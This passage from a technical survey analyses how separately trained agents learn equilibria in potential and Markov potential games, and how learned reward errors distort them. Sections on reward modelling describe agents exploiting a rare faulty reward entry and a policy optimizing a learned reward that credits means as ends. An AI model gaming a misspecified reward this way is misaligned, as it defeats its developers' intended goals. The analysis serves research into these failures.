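Even players who take turns in an exact potential game may need a very long time to reach a pure equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) proved that finding one in a congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems where the goal is a local optimum and it is easy to check whether an improving step exists. A fast method for a PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody knows one. The paper also shows that in some congestion games, every improvement path from certain starting points is exponentially long. This second result rests on no unproved assumption. The slow cases involve long series of tiny improvements, which players who ignore small gains avoid.

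Logit response is meant to reach the maximum of Φ, which is a harder goal, and it can take even longer. Maddux and colleagues gave the first upper limit on its convergence time for general potential games. Suppose that the five agents must reach an expected Φ within 0.1 of the maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that only one other joint action has a Φ within 0.05 of the maximum. The upper limit is then more than 10³⁰⁰ rounds, though the paper does not establish how close this is to the actual convergence time. If the players are interchangeable, the limit grows only polynomially with their number.

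Maddux and colleagues say that growth that is exponential in the number of players is unavoidable for general games, because maximising Φ is NP-complete. That doesn't follow, because an NP-complete problem might have a method that takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

A simpler argument gives the same conclusion for agents who learn only from their rewards. Suppose 20 agents with four actions each all receive a reward of 1 at a single joint action and 0 at every other. There are about 1.1 trillion joint actions, and in each round the agent whose turn it is can compare only four of them. If each joint action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, the agents need more than 100 billion rounds on average to find it.

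### Play that never settles

A sink equilibrium describes where play goes when it doesn't converge. A sink is a set of joint actions that best response never leaves once it enters, and within which it can get from any joint action to any other. A sink equilibrium is the long-run share of time that play spends at each joint action in a sink. Every finite game has at least one. Konda, Chandan and Marden (2024) credit the idea to Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) in *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium*.

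In the altered game with −θ, all four joint actions form one sink, and play spends a quarter of its time at each. Player 1 then averages about 0.25 per round and player 2 averages 0.75. Both do better than at the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is mixed and gives them 0 and 2/3. But the tiny change in one reward has cut their total from about 2 to about 1, since the original game's equilibrium gave them θ and 2.

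Konda and colleagues also bound the loss in games where each agent's reward differs from a common objective W by at most a fraction β of W, and best responses are unique. In one of their examples, n agents choose which parts of a region to monitor, and W is the total value of the parts they cover. The average W at a sink equilibrium is then at least (1 − 4nβ)/2 of the best possible. This guarantee is 50% when β is zero. When β is 1%, it falls to 40% for five agents and to zero for 25.

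The factor of n is much milder than the factor of h in the bound for better response, because the theorem concerns the average value of W rather than the largest gain available at any moment. Konda and colleagues consider the bound conservative, since it assumes the worst possible error at every joint action. They also show that some closeness to W is necessary, by constructing games that satisfy a standard condition for good equilibria but whose only sink equilibrium has a W of zero.

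## Reinforcement learning by separate agents in Markov games

The learning rules above evaluate an action by its reward in the current round. In a Markov game, actions also affect later states, so reinforcement learning uses an estimate of long-run value instead. Let Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the expected long-run value to player i of taking action aᵢ once in state s and then returning to its current policy, while the other players keep to theirs.

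### Independent policy gradient

In independent policy gradient, all players repeat three steps at the same time:

1. Each player works out Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for its own actions. The simplest theorems assume that it knows these values exactly.
2. Each player computes how its long-run value responds to a small increase in each of its own probabilities. These derivatives are its gradient, ∂Vᵢ/∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = d(s) · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/(1 − γ), where d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in state s.
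3. Each player adds λ times its gradient to its probabilities, where λ is the step size, and then moves to the nearest numbers that are valid probabilities.

Suppose an agent bids high or low with probability 1/2 each, and the additions are 0.3 and 0.1. The sums are 0.8 and 0.6, and the nearest valid probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

In a Markov potential game, any change in player i's own policy changes Vᵢ and Φ by the same amount. This is true of arbitrarily small changes, so the derivative of Vᵢ with respect to each of player i's probabilities equals the derivative of Φ. The gradient of Φ is the list of these derivatives for all the players:

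∇Φ = (∇₁V₁, ∇₂V₂, …, ∇_N V_N),

where ∇ᵢ means the derivatives with respect to player i's own probabilities. The separate steps therefore combine into one step of gradient ascent on Φ, the same step that a central trainer who knew Φ would take. Updating simultaneously does no harm if λ is small, because the effect of the players' moves on each other is then of order λ², while the rise in Φ is of order λ.

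Gradient ascent can stop at a point that is not the maximum of Φ, but such a point is still an equilibrium. If player i switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′, its gain is

(1/(1 − γ)) · Σₛ d′(s) · Σₐ [πᵢ′(a | s) − πᵢ(a | s)] · Qᵢ(s, a),

where d′(s) is the share of time spent in s after the switch. If the player already uses only its highest-valued actions in every state, no term in this sum over states can be positive, so it has nothing to gain.

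The gain in this formula depends on how often the new policy visits each state, but the gradient depends on how often the current policy does. A state that play currently reaches once in a million steps therefore contributes little to the gradient, even if a better policy would spend most of its time there. For this reason, many convergence bounds contain a mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a state and how likely play is to start there. This coefficient is at least 1 and can grow with the number of states.

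Leonardos and colleagues gave the first proof of global convergence in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, a 2022 conference paper. Ding and colleagues followed the same year with *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, whose bounds do not depend explicitly on the number of states. With exact gradients, the methods in both papers reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². Each update raises the potential Φ by an amount proportional to the square of the step's length, while the most any player could gain by deviating is at most proportional to the step's length. Since Φ is bounded, only about 1/ε² updates can take place while some player could still gain more than ε.

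These results guarantee that some joint policy reached during training is nearly stable, but not that the last one is. Etesami credits Fox and colleagues with a proof that the final policies converge under natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step to the geometry of probabilities, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

### A potential in every state is not enough

All of this requires a potential for long-run values, and a potential within each state does not guarantee one. A delayed version of matching pennies is an extreme case. Two players each show heads or tails and receive nothing at first. If the coins match, the game moves to a state where player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1, whatever they do there. If the coins differ, it moves to a state with those rewards reversed. Then the game ends.

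Every state has an exact potential, because no action affects any reward in the state where a player takes it. But suppose player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Their long-run values are

V₁ = γ(2x − 1)(2y − 1) and V₂ = −γ(2x − 1)(2y − 1).

If Φ existed, its derivative with respect to x would have to be 2γ(2y − 1), and its derivative with respect to y −2γ(2x − 1). Differentiating the first with respect to y gives 4γ, and differentiating the second with respect to x gives −4γ. These must be equal for a smooth function, so there is no Φ. The game's α is 2γ, which is also the most that either player can ever gain. Under independent policy gradient, the players circle the 50–50 equilibrium, and each simultaneous update takes them a little further from it.

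For this reason, Guo and colleagues could only bound α for Markov congestion games, even though every state of such a game is a congestion game with Rosenthal's potential. The last two results below avoid the problem because they cover games in which each player has a state that no other player can affect.

### Nash regret when α is positive

If Φ tracks long-run values only to within α, the separate gradients no longer combine exactly into the gradient of Φ. To measure how well learning then works, Guo and colleagues use Nash regret. After each update t, take the player with the most to gain by deviating alone from the current joint policy πᵗ, and record that gain. Nash regret is the average of these numbers over T updates:

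Nash-regret(T) = (1/T) · Σₜ maxᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ].

If the average is at most ε, at least one of the joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but the average does not identify which one. For example, the Nash regret is 0.1 if nine out of ten joint policies are exact Nash equilibria and an agent could gain 1 by deviating from the tenth.

The first of their two algorithms is a version of independent policy gradient that Ding and colleagues introduced. It drops the factor d(s)/(1 − γ) from the gradient, so players learn as fast in rare states as in common ones. The paper proves two bounds for it. As training continues, the part of each bound that depends on T vanishes. The remaining term grows as N·α^(1/4) in the first bound and as N^(3/2)·α^(1/2) in the second, where N is the number of players. The second term shrinks faster as α approaches zero, but the second bound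 depends more heavily on γ and on how much policies differ in how often they visit each state.

These roots make a large difference. With α = 0.01, a peak of Φ is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, but the square root of α is 0.1 and the fourth root is 0.32, before any other factors. The roots appear because the definition of α allows the same error for a tiny change of policy as for a complete one. The proof must therefore allow Φ to fall by up to N²α at every update, however short the step. This bounds the average squared step length only to order N²α. The possible gain from deviating is proportional to the step length, so its bound contains √α.

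The other factors are larger still. In a game with five agents, four actions each, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, no long-run value exceeds 10. With the constants in the proof and the smallest possible mismatch coefficients, the better of the two bounds falls below 10 only if α is less than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward bias bound guarantees an α that small only if the agents' rewards lie within about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of a common reward. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for systems whose rewards differ by 1%, or even by one part in a billion.

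The second algorithm, sequential maximum improvement, adds a bonus for randomness to the rewards and computes how much each player could gain in each state by changing its action probabilities there for a single step. It then updates only the player and state with the largest gain. The remaining error grows as N^(3/4)·α^(1/4) when α is small, which is a better dependence on N. But someone must compare the players' possible gains before every update, so competing developers would have to reveal those gains and measure them in the same units.

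### The experiments

The theorems assume exact values of Qᵢ, but Guo and colleagues estimated these from samples in their experiments. Both algorithms converged. Gradient ascent was faster in the earlier example of voting on a project, and sequential improvement was faster in a congestion game with eight players and four facilities.

In the congestion game, each player's reward is the number of players at its facility times 1, 2, 4 or 6, depending on the facility. A facility with more than four players becomes congested, which reduces the reward of everyone there by 100, and it recovers once it has two players or fewer. According to the paper, when only the most valuable facility was congested, two players went there to restore it while four chose the second most valuable.

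Taken at face value, this is not close to an equilibrium. Each of the two players at the congested facility gets 2 × 6 − 100 = −88. Either could move to one of the two least valuable facilities and get at least 1, and the congested facility would still recover. The paper's measure of convergence would not detect this, because it is the distance between the current and final policies, which reaches zero at the end of any run. For the vote, the paper also reports Nash regret, which is far below what the theorem's dependence on γ would suggest. The paper concludes that its bounds may be loose and calls for tighter ones.

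### Learning from rewards alone

A deployed agent does not know its exact long-run values. It sees states and its own rewards, and has to estimate the rest while other agents change their behaviour. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, analyse a method that needs nothing more. After every step of play, each agent makes two updates:

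- The critic, its table of estimated Q-values, moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state.
- The actor, its policy, moves a small fraction of the way towards the action that the critic currently rates highest in the state just visited.

The agent also picks a random action with small probability, so it keeps learning about every action. The actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so the policies eventually change slowly enough to be effectively fixed while the critic learns.

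The paper replaces α with a closeness parameter c. The change in Φ may differ from the deviating player's gain by at most c times the size of the policy change, so the allowed error shrinks as the policy change does. This avoids the cause of the square root. The parameter also suits mismatched rewards because, if every reward lies within κ of a common reward, the differences from the common reward can distort the effect of a small policy change only in proportion to κ, which makes c proportional to κ.

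Maheshwari and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policies converge to a set where Φ is at least as high as the lowest Φ at any Zc-Nash equilibrium, apart from a small allowance for exploration. As with fictitious play, a joint policy can have a high Φ without being nearly stable. The factor Z grows with the number of players, the number of states and how much policies differ in how often they visit each state. For five agents, ten states and γ = 0.9, Z is at least 224, so if c is 0.001, the tolerance Zc is at least 0.22. A second theorem shows that the policies end up near a single equilibrium if the game has finitely many equilibria, Φ is sufficiently smooth and c is small enough. Neither theorem limits how long convergence takes.

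Etesami gave such limits in September 2026. The bounds apply to Markov α-potential games in which each player sees the state and its own realised cost. They contain no mismatch coefficient, and they hold with high probability in a single run rather than on average over many runs. In the episodic version, players hold their policies fixed while they collect samples and then update together. The part of the average possible gain that training can remove shrinks as T^(−1/4). In the fully online version, each player gets one cost per step and immediately updates its policy in the state it has just visited, and the rate is T^(−2/15).

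Both rates are slow. Cutting the removable part to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much training in the episodic version and about 32 million times as much in the online one. Other terms remain however long training lasts, and they come from α, any bias in the players' estimates, and how strongly a single player's action can affect the next state.

If Φ is itself the long-run value of some one-step function, the α term in the bound is just α, with no root or multiplier. The long-run common reward R has this form, so this result is the most promising of the online results for systems with slightly different rewards. Etesami also applies the theory to job owners who choose among machines with changing conditions and learn only from their own delays. This is close to the computing cluster, except that the agents choose machines instead of bidding.

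The bounds still require that agents keep exploring and that play can reach every state within a limited time, because an agent can't learn the value of a state it never sees.

### Learning from logged data

Developers may prefer not to let their agents experiment on live systems. Chen and Zhang study what players can learn from a fixed log of n past rounds, each recording the context and every player's actions and rewards. The setting is a contextual bandit, which is simpler than a Markov game. A context arrives at random, the players act once, and their actions don't affect the next context. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each player's objective includes the KL penalty for moving away from its reference policy.

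The algorithm, Offline Potential Mirror Descent, has two stages. First, each player fits a function to the log that predicts its reward from the context and the joint action. The players then simulate the game with these predictions, starting from their reference policies. In each simulated round, a player computes its best response to the others' current policies, taking the penalty into account:

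best response ∝ reference policy × exp(η × predicted reward).

A smaller η means a stronger penalty. The player's new policy is a weighted geometric mean of its current policy and this best response:

new policy ∝ (current policy)^(η/(η+λ)) × (best response)^(λ/(η+λ)).

A small λ therefore keeps the player close to its current policy. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the joint policy from a randomly chosen round.

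The theorem concerns the sum, over all m players, of what each could gain by deviating alone. The expected value of this sum is at most

Õ(m^(3/2)/√T) + mα + Õ(m · η · e^(η(m−1)) · C · log(|𝒬|/δ)/n),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, |𝒬| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the optimisation error, which more computation reduces. The second is the structural error, which nothing reduces. The third is the statistical error from having a limited log. The constant C measures how well the log covers situations in which one player does something unusual while the others follow their reference policies. Since the developers know those policies, they can estimate C in advance, whereas earlier theory required coverage around an equilibrium that nobody had yet found.

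The paper calls the result an α-Nash equilibrium, but a limit of mα on the sum does not guarantee that, because one player could account for the whole sum. With ten players, the limit guaranteed for each is 10α.

The paper's main claim is that the statistical error falls as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much. Errors in the predicted rewards affect the estimated values of a player's current policy and its best response with opposite signs. As the two policies approach each other, these errors cancel, leaving only squared errors.

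The factor e^(η(m−1)) can outweigh this advantage. Each opponent's policy can make an action up to e^η times as likely as the reference policy does, and these ratios multiply across m − 1 opponents. For ten players and η = 1, the factor is about 8,100, even though η = 1 is a strong penalty for departing from the reference policy. If a player's reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one is better by the full range of rewards, the player's best response still chooses the worse action 27% of the time. With η = 5, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is far too large for any logarithmic term to offset.

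The proof also has two gaps that matter for mismatched rewards. First, it assumes that the game with *predicted* rewards is an α-potential game, but the players fit their predictions separately. If every prediction is within e of the true reward, the predicted game may be only an (α + 2e)-potential game, and e typically falls only as 1/√n. The proof therefore supports the fast rate only if the predictions preserve the potential structure. Second, one step appears to multiply the structural error by a factor that grows as the smallest probability in any reference policy shrinks, and the stated mα omits this factor.

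Here too, "decentralised" means only that each player optimises its own objective. Each player still needs a record of everybody's past actions and must know the others' current policies in every simulated round.

### When each player controls only its own state

Stronger results are possible when players affect each other's rewards but not each other's states. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, by Plank and Zhang (2026), studies players who each steer a randomly drifting state, such as a position or an opinion. In one example, player i minimizes a penalty on its own effort plus, for each other player j, ωᵢⱼ times its squared distance from j. Each player's policy responds only to that player's own state, and each player trains its policy by gradient descent on its own objective.

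If ωᵢⱼ = ωⱼᵢ for every pair, the game has an exact potential, and the policies converge linearly to an equilibrium: every update shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage. Each extra digit of accuracy then costs the same number of updates, whereas with a rate of 1/ε² each digit costs a hundred times as much as the one before. If the weights differ, learning converges just as fast to an approximate equilibrium, whose error is proportional to

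C_Q = the largest value, over players i, of Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|.

As in one-shot games, differences in taste, such as different destinations, add nothing to the error, but differences in how players react to each other do add to it. Many small differences can add as much as one large one. A player whose weights differ by 0.01 from those of each of 100 others contributes 1 to the sum, the same as a single pair that differs by 1.

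The error here is proportional to the asymmetry rather than to its square root, because the costs are quadratic and the paper assumes that Φ has a single valley. This result depends on that favourable structure and should not be expected in general, since language-model agents are unlikely to have such simple objectives.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, from May 2026, drops the assumption that players can see the state. Each player gets noisy observations of its own state and none of the others' states. If the players could see the state, the game would have an exact potential. Partial observation complicates the problem because a player's best action may depend on everything it has observed so far.

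The paper's solution is to let policies depend on only the last L observations and actions. It assumes that the influence of older information fades by a factor of at least 1 − ρ per step. The resulting game with limited memory is an α-potential game with

α ≤ 8H²(1 − ρ)^(L−1),

where H is the number of steps in an episode. For H = 20 and ρ = 0.5, a memory of 17 steps gives an α of at most 0.05, compared with total rewards of up to 20. Here α comes from forgetting, not from any mismatch between rewards.

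The players collect a batch of episodes, estimate how their own observations evolve and what rewards follow, and shift their policies part of the way towards the best action. With high probability, one of the resulting joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The amount of data required grows exponentially with L, but not with the number of players. For the example above, with ε = 0.5, two players who each have two actions and two possible observations, and a probability of at least 0.1 for every observation, the theorem requires more than 10⁵⁵ episodes before each update.

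On the computing cluster, agents also cannot see each other's budgets and deadlines. But their bids change a shared queue, so the assumption of separate states fails there.

### What each theorem assumes

In the table, only the results of Maheshwari and colleagues, Etesami, and the paper on partial observation rely solely on an agent's own experience. The paper on partial observation also requires all players to agree in advance on the same algorithm. Ding and colleagues have a version that estimates gradients from samples, but the table lists their version with exact gradients.

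| Result | What a player must know | When players update | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues; Ding and colleagues | Its own exact gradient | All at once | None, since gradients are given |
| Guo and colleagues, gradient ascent | Its own exact Q-values | All at once | None, since values are given |
| Guo and colleagues, sequential improvement | Its exact Q-values, and whether its possible gain is the largest | One player, in one state, at a time | None, since values are given |
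| Maheshwari and colleagues | The state and its own rewards | All at every step, in the state just visited | One continuous run |
| Etesami, episodic | The state and its own costs | All at once, after a period with fixed policies | Batches of samples from live play |
| Etesami, online | The state and its own costs | All at every step, in the state just visited | One cost per player per step |
| Chen and Zhang | Past joint actions, its own past rewards and the others' current policies | All at once, in simulation | A fixed log that covers deviations by single players |
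| *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* | Its own state and the gradient of its own cost | All at once | None, since gradients are given |
| *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* | Its own observations, actions and rewards | All at once, after a batch of episodes with fixed policies | New episodes for every update |

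## Whether real reward errors are bounded in the required sense

The theorems about learning need α to be small. The argument that it is small for separately trained systems starts from κ, a maximum over every state and joint action, which ordinary training does not measure. Developers of language models usually fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to people's choices between pairs of outputs, and judge it by its average error on similar pairs. The error bounds in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise limit an average, the expected loss over the distribution that produced the comparisons.

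### Small on average, large somewhere

Suppose that two agents have 100 actions each, which makes 10,000 joint actions, and that their developers intend both to receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Agent 2's reward is correct, and agent 1's is wrong at only one joint action, where it is 1 instead of 0. Agent 1's average error over all joint actions is 0.0001, but κ, measured from the intended reward, is 1. Measuring from a common reward of 1/2 at that joint action would lower κ to 1/2, its smallest possible value. The gains around a four-cycle through the faulty joint action sum to 1 or −1, so α is 1/4.

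A test on 1,000 randomly chosen joint actions would miss the fault 90% of the time. A learning agent is much more likely to find it. Whenever agent 2 plays its part of the faulty joint action, agent 1 needs to try at most 100 actions to find a reward as high as any in the game, and its updates then favour the action that produced it.

If every joint action makes up at least a share p of the data, the largest error is at most the average error divided by p. With 10,000 equally common joint actions, guaranteeing κ ≤ 0.01 requires an average error of at most 0.000001. Logs of past behaviour cover joint actions far less evenly, and the average error on them puts no limit on the error for joint actions that nobody has tried.

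Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved a similar result for single agents. They measure harm by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable value under the true reward. If the data cover every state and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the coverage. For any fixed average error, however small, optimising the learned reward can produce high regret under some data distributions. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy don't remove the problem in general.

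Later work only partly closes the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* reweights old comparisons so that they resemble the policy's behaviour as it changes during training. This gives a more relevant average, but reweighting cannot make up for behaviour missing from the data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a policy that learns a proxy for the intended goal because the situations that distinguish the two are rare in training. Maximising average value permits such a policy, since failing in rare situations barely lowers the average, but minimising the largest expected regret rules it out. For separately trained systems, though, the rare situations include whatever other developers' systems might do, and no developer can easily generate all of those.

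### Errors that more data does not remove

Some reward errors come from how people's choices are interpreted, so collecting more choices doesn't help. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that give credit for a means as if it were an end. In their three-state example, an agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0 and rarely succeeds when it tries to leave. Success takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M once and returns the agent to the start.

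With M = 20 and a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each attempt, an agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 19/102, or about 0.19, per step. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. Always moving on then earns about 0.21 per step in learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that optimizes the learned reward therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. An agent that behaves as intended spends about 1% of its time in the intermediate state, so the average error of the learned reward on data from that agent is only about 0.02.

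No policy can average more than 0.19 over the long run, and the worst averages −1. The largest error here is 2, which exceeds the difference between any two policies' averages, even though it is only a tenth of the reward of 20. κ therefore counts as small only if it is small compared with the average rewards policies can achieve, which may be much less than the largest single reward.

Marklund and colleagues also show how preference data produce this error. Suppose people choose between two transitions by considering both the immediate reward and how good the resulting state is. The standard method assumes that they consider only the reward. Even with unlimited data, it learns the long-run value of each state, plus a constant, and treats that as the reward. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. The harmless bonuses for progress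 described earlier cancel from one step to the next, but with this error the agent collects the value of a good state again at every step it spends there.

κ can stay small if two developers make the same mistake. It grows when people share an end but disagree about means. Two teams on the computing cluster might both want finished jobs, while one thinks it wise to reserve slots early and the other thinks it wasteful. Their agents could learn opposite rewards for holding a slot.

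### The best case for a uniform bound

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable result for the first premise. Each agent has its own teacher, who compares pairs of short stretches of play and picks the one in which that agent contributed more. A separate reward model learns from each teacher's choices, and the agents then train on the sum of all the reward models. The paper proves that, as comparisons accumulate, each learned reward approaches the teacher's true reward uniformly, up to a change of scale and an added constant, so even the largest error goes to zero, as κ requires.

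If every learned reward is within e of the truth everywhere, an equilibrium under the learned sum is an ε-Nash equilibrium under the true one, with

ε = 2ne/(1 − γ)

for n agents. This has the same form as the tighter bound on α in Markov games, with ne in place of κ, because n errors of size e can add up in the sum. For three agents, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ε is 6. If each agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, that compares with long-run totals of up to 300.

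The uniform convergence holds only in the limit, and only where the comparisons cover the relevant states and joint actions. For a finite number of comparisons N, the paper bounds the average *squared* error, and that bound shrinks no faster than 1/√N. The bound on the typical error therefore shrinks no faster than N^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times as many comparisons. The theorem about equilibria assumes that the largest error over all states and joint actions shrinks as 1/√N, which doesn't follow from a bound on the average.

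The change of scale also matters because the standard model of choice turns differences in reward into probabilities, so a rater who chooses more consistently appears to have larger rewards. If two developers have the same goal but one has more consistent raters, they would learn the same reward on different scales. This difference is enough to make α large until someone rescales the rewards.

The paper also assumes most of what the first premise is supposed to establish. It assumes that there is one true global reward and that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's policy if and only if the change raises the global return, so the global return is an ordinal potential for the teachers' preferences. No preferred change can harm the other agents more than it benefits the agent that makes it. Training is centralized and uses one summed reward, so α is zero during training however wrong that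 reward is. In the experiments, hand-written rules stood in for the teachers. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in three simulated coordination tasks, though slightly worse in one of them. On a simulated phone production line, they matched the agents trained on the true reward.

The teachers keep comparing new stretches of play from the current policies, which corrects the reward models on the behaviour that optimisation produces. This addresses the gap between average and worst-case error. A developer could do the same for its own agent, but the joint actions that come up also depend on systems it doesn't control.

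### Accuracy where it is needed

κ covers every joint action, but the stability of a single outcome depends only on the rewards there and after one unilateral deviation. For five agents with four actions each, that is 16 joint actions out of 1,024.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for learning from preference data in Markov games. Data that cover an equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it are enough to learn an equilibrium, but data that cover only the equilibrium are not, because they contain no evidence about what a deviating player would get. The result assumes that rewards are linear in a known list of features, and the algorithm in the proof is too slow for practical use. In experiments with a simpler method, adding varied and even trivial play to expert demonstrations improved the results.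 Standard training also produced "sparse and spiky" rewards, which Zhang and colleagues had to smooth out. A spiky reward can have a large maximum error even when its average error is small.

Since nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, the safe choice is for the data to cover all policies, but Zhang and colleagues consider this too strong a requirement for many settings. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) makes an assumption of this type, that the data cover every direction of the feature space. When rewards are linear in a few known features, such coverage controls the error everywhere and may take far fewer comparisons than there are joint actions, but reward models for language-model agents don't come with a list of such features.

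### Large errors with small probability

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, studied reward errors that are rare but can be any size. With probability 1 − ε, every player has exactly the reward in the game under study and knows that it does. Otherwise, some player's reward may be anything. This model suits a population of AI systems in which training occasionally goes badly wrong. An equilibrium is robust if, for small enough ε, every such perturbed game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

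Even a game's only equilibrium can fail this test. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails or plays safe. Playing safe always gives 1/4. A player who shows a coin gets 1 if it differs from one particular neighbour's coin, −1 if it matches, and 0 if that neighbour plays safe. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays safe, and a player who deviates alone gets 0 instead of 1/4.

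Now suppose that, in a rare situation, player 3's reward makes it show heads whatever the others do. Player 1 gets a signal that does not quite reveal the situation, but makes it at least 2/3 likely that player 3 is showing heads. Anything above 5/8 is enough for player 1 to prefer tails. Player 2 has a signal that makes player 1's tails at least 2/3 likely, so it shows heads, and player 3 then reacts to player 2 in a slightly less unusual situation. The chain continues through every situation, and nobody ever plays safe, however small ε is. (The players average about 1/3 each instead of 1/4, so losing the original equilibrium does them no harm.)

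The chain requires the players' signals about rewards to be linked in a particular way. Kajii and Morris state that every strict equilibrium, one where any player who deviates alone does worse, is robust if these signals are independent or the number of situations has a fixed limit. Systems trained wholly separately might have nearly independent signals, but systems built on the same base model might not, since a flaw in one is evidence of a flaw in the others.

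An exact potential protects one equilibrium even when signals are linked. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved that if a single joint action a* maximises Φ, it is robust to rare errors that give the affected player a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. The proof averages Φ over all situations, with the affected players fixed at their dominant actions. A plan that maximises this average is an equilibrium, because any player with the correct reward gains exactly what Φ gains. Let Φ₁ be the highest value of Φ, Φ₂ the second highest and Φ₀ the lowest. If all unaffected players chose a*, the average would be at least (1 − ε)Φ₁ + εΦ₀. If players are at a* for only a share q of the time, the average is at most qΦ₁ + (1 − q)Φ₂. The maximising plan must therefore satisfy

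q ≥ 1 − ε(Φ₁ − Φ₀)/(Φ₁ − Φ₂).

For the two identical vehicles, Φ is 9 when both take the autobahn and 8 or 2 otherwise, so q ≥ 1 − 7ε. If at least one vehicle has a faulty reward 1% of the time, some equilibrium still has both on the autobahn at least 93% of the time. The bound weakens quickly as systems are added, because ε is the probability that at least one of them has a faulty reward. With 100 systems that each fail independently 1% of the time, ε is 63%, and q can't be guaranteed to exceed 37% in any game.

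Ui's theorem also requires an exact potential, so it does not apply to games with a small positive α. It covers only the global maximum of Φ, whereas better response can stop at a lower local maximum. It guarantees only that some equilibrium of the perturbed game stays close to a*. The perturbed game may have other equilibria, and the theorem does not establish which one learning would reach.

The guarantee changes again when players cannot see everything that affects their rewards, as with the private budgets and deadlines on the computing cluster. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, give an example with two players who always receive the same reward. There are two equally likely states, and neither player knows which one they are in. In one state they get 1 for choosing the same action, and in the other they get 1 for choosing different actions, so every joint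 action is worth 1/2 on average. Adding a rare third state and private signals starts a chain like the one above. As the third state becomes rarer, the players coordinate correctly almost every time, which no equilibrium of the original game achieves. So even a team game, where κ is zero, may have no robust ordinary equilibrium. Morris and Ui recover a guarantee by allowing the players' actions to be correlated. They show that the set of such correlated equilibria that maximise the expected potential is robust.

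### When the principals are rivals

Both models of error measure how far real rewards depart from a set of correct rewards. Competition between principals differs because each agent's reward may be exactly what its principal wants. For two agents, we can split the rewards into a shared part, (u₁ + u₂)/2, and a conflicting part, (u₁ − u₂)/2, which one agent adds and the other subtracts. The smallest possible κ is the largest size of the conflicting part. When one principal's gain is the other's loss, the shared part is constant, so only the conflicting part affects the agents' incentives.

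The Cournot game, a standard model of competition between firms, shows how large this part can be. Each of two firms chooses a quantity xᵢ and earns xᵢ(15 − x₁ − x₂), because more supply lowers the price. If quantities can range from 0 to 7.5, one firm can earn 56.25 while the other earns nothing, so κ is at least 28. No useful common reward exists. But the game has an exact potential,

Φ = 15(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂,

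because each firm's quantity affects the other's marginal profit by the same amount. As with the two identical vehicles, the first premise of the hopeful argument is false, yet α is zero.

Other rivalries, such as the auction for a computing slot and matching pennies, have a large α relative to the gains at stake. When agents are rivals, κ is therefore nearly useless for determining α, and we have to examine how the agents react to each other.

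### Rewards inferred from play

The reward that a language-model agent acts on may also differ from the one in its instructions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play the Cournot game above, each in an isolated session. They then fitted a reward of the form

Vᵢ = own profit + θᵢ × (the other's profit) − (νᵢ/2)(xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

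where θᵢ is the weight on the other agent's profit and νᵢ is a penalty for unequal quantities. If νᵢ is zero and the agent's choice maximises Vᵢ against the other's last quantity, then θᵢ = (15 − 2xᵢ − xⱼ)/xⱼ.

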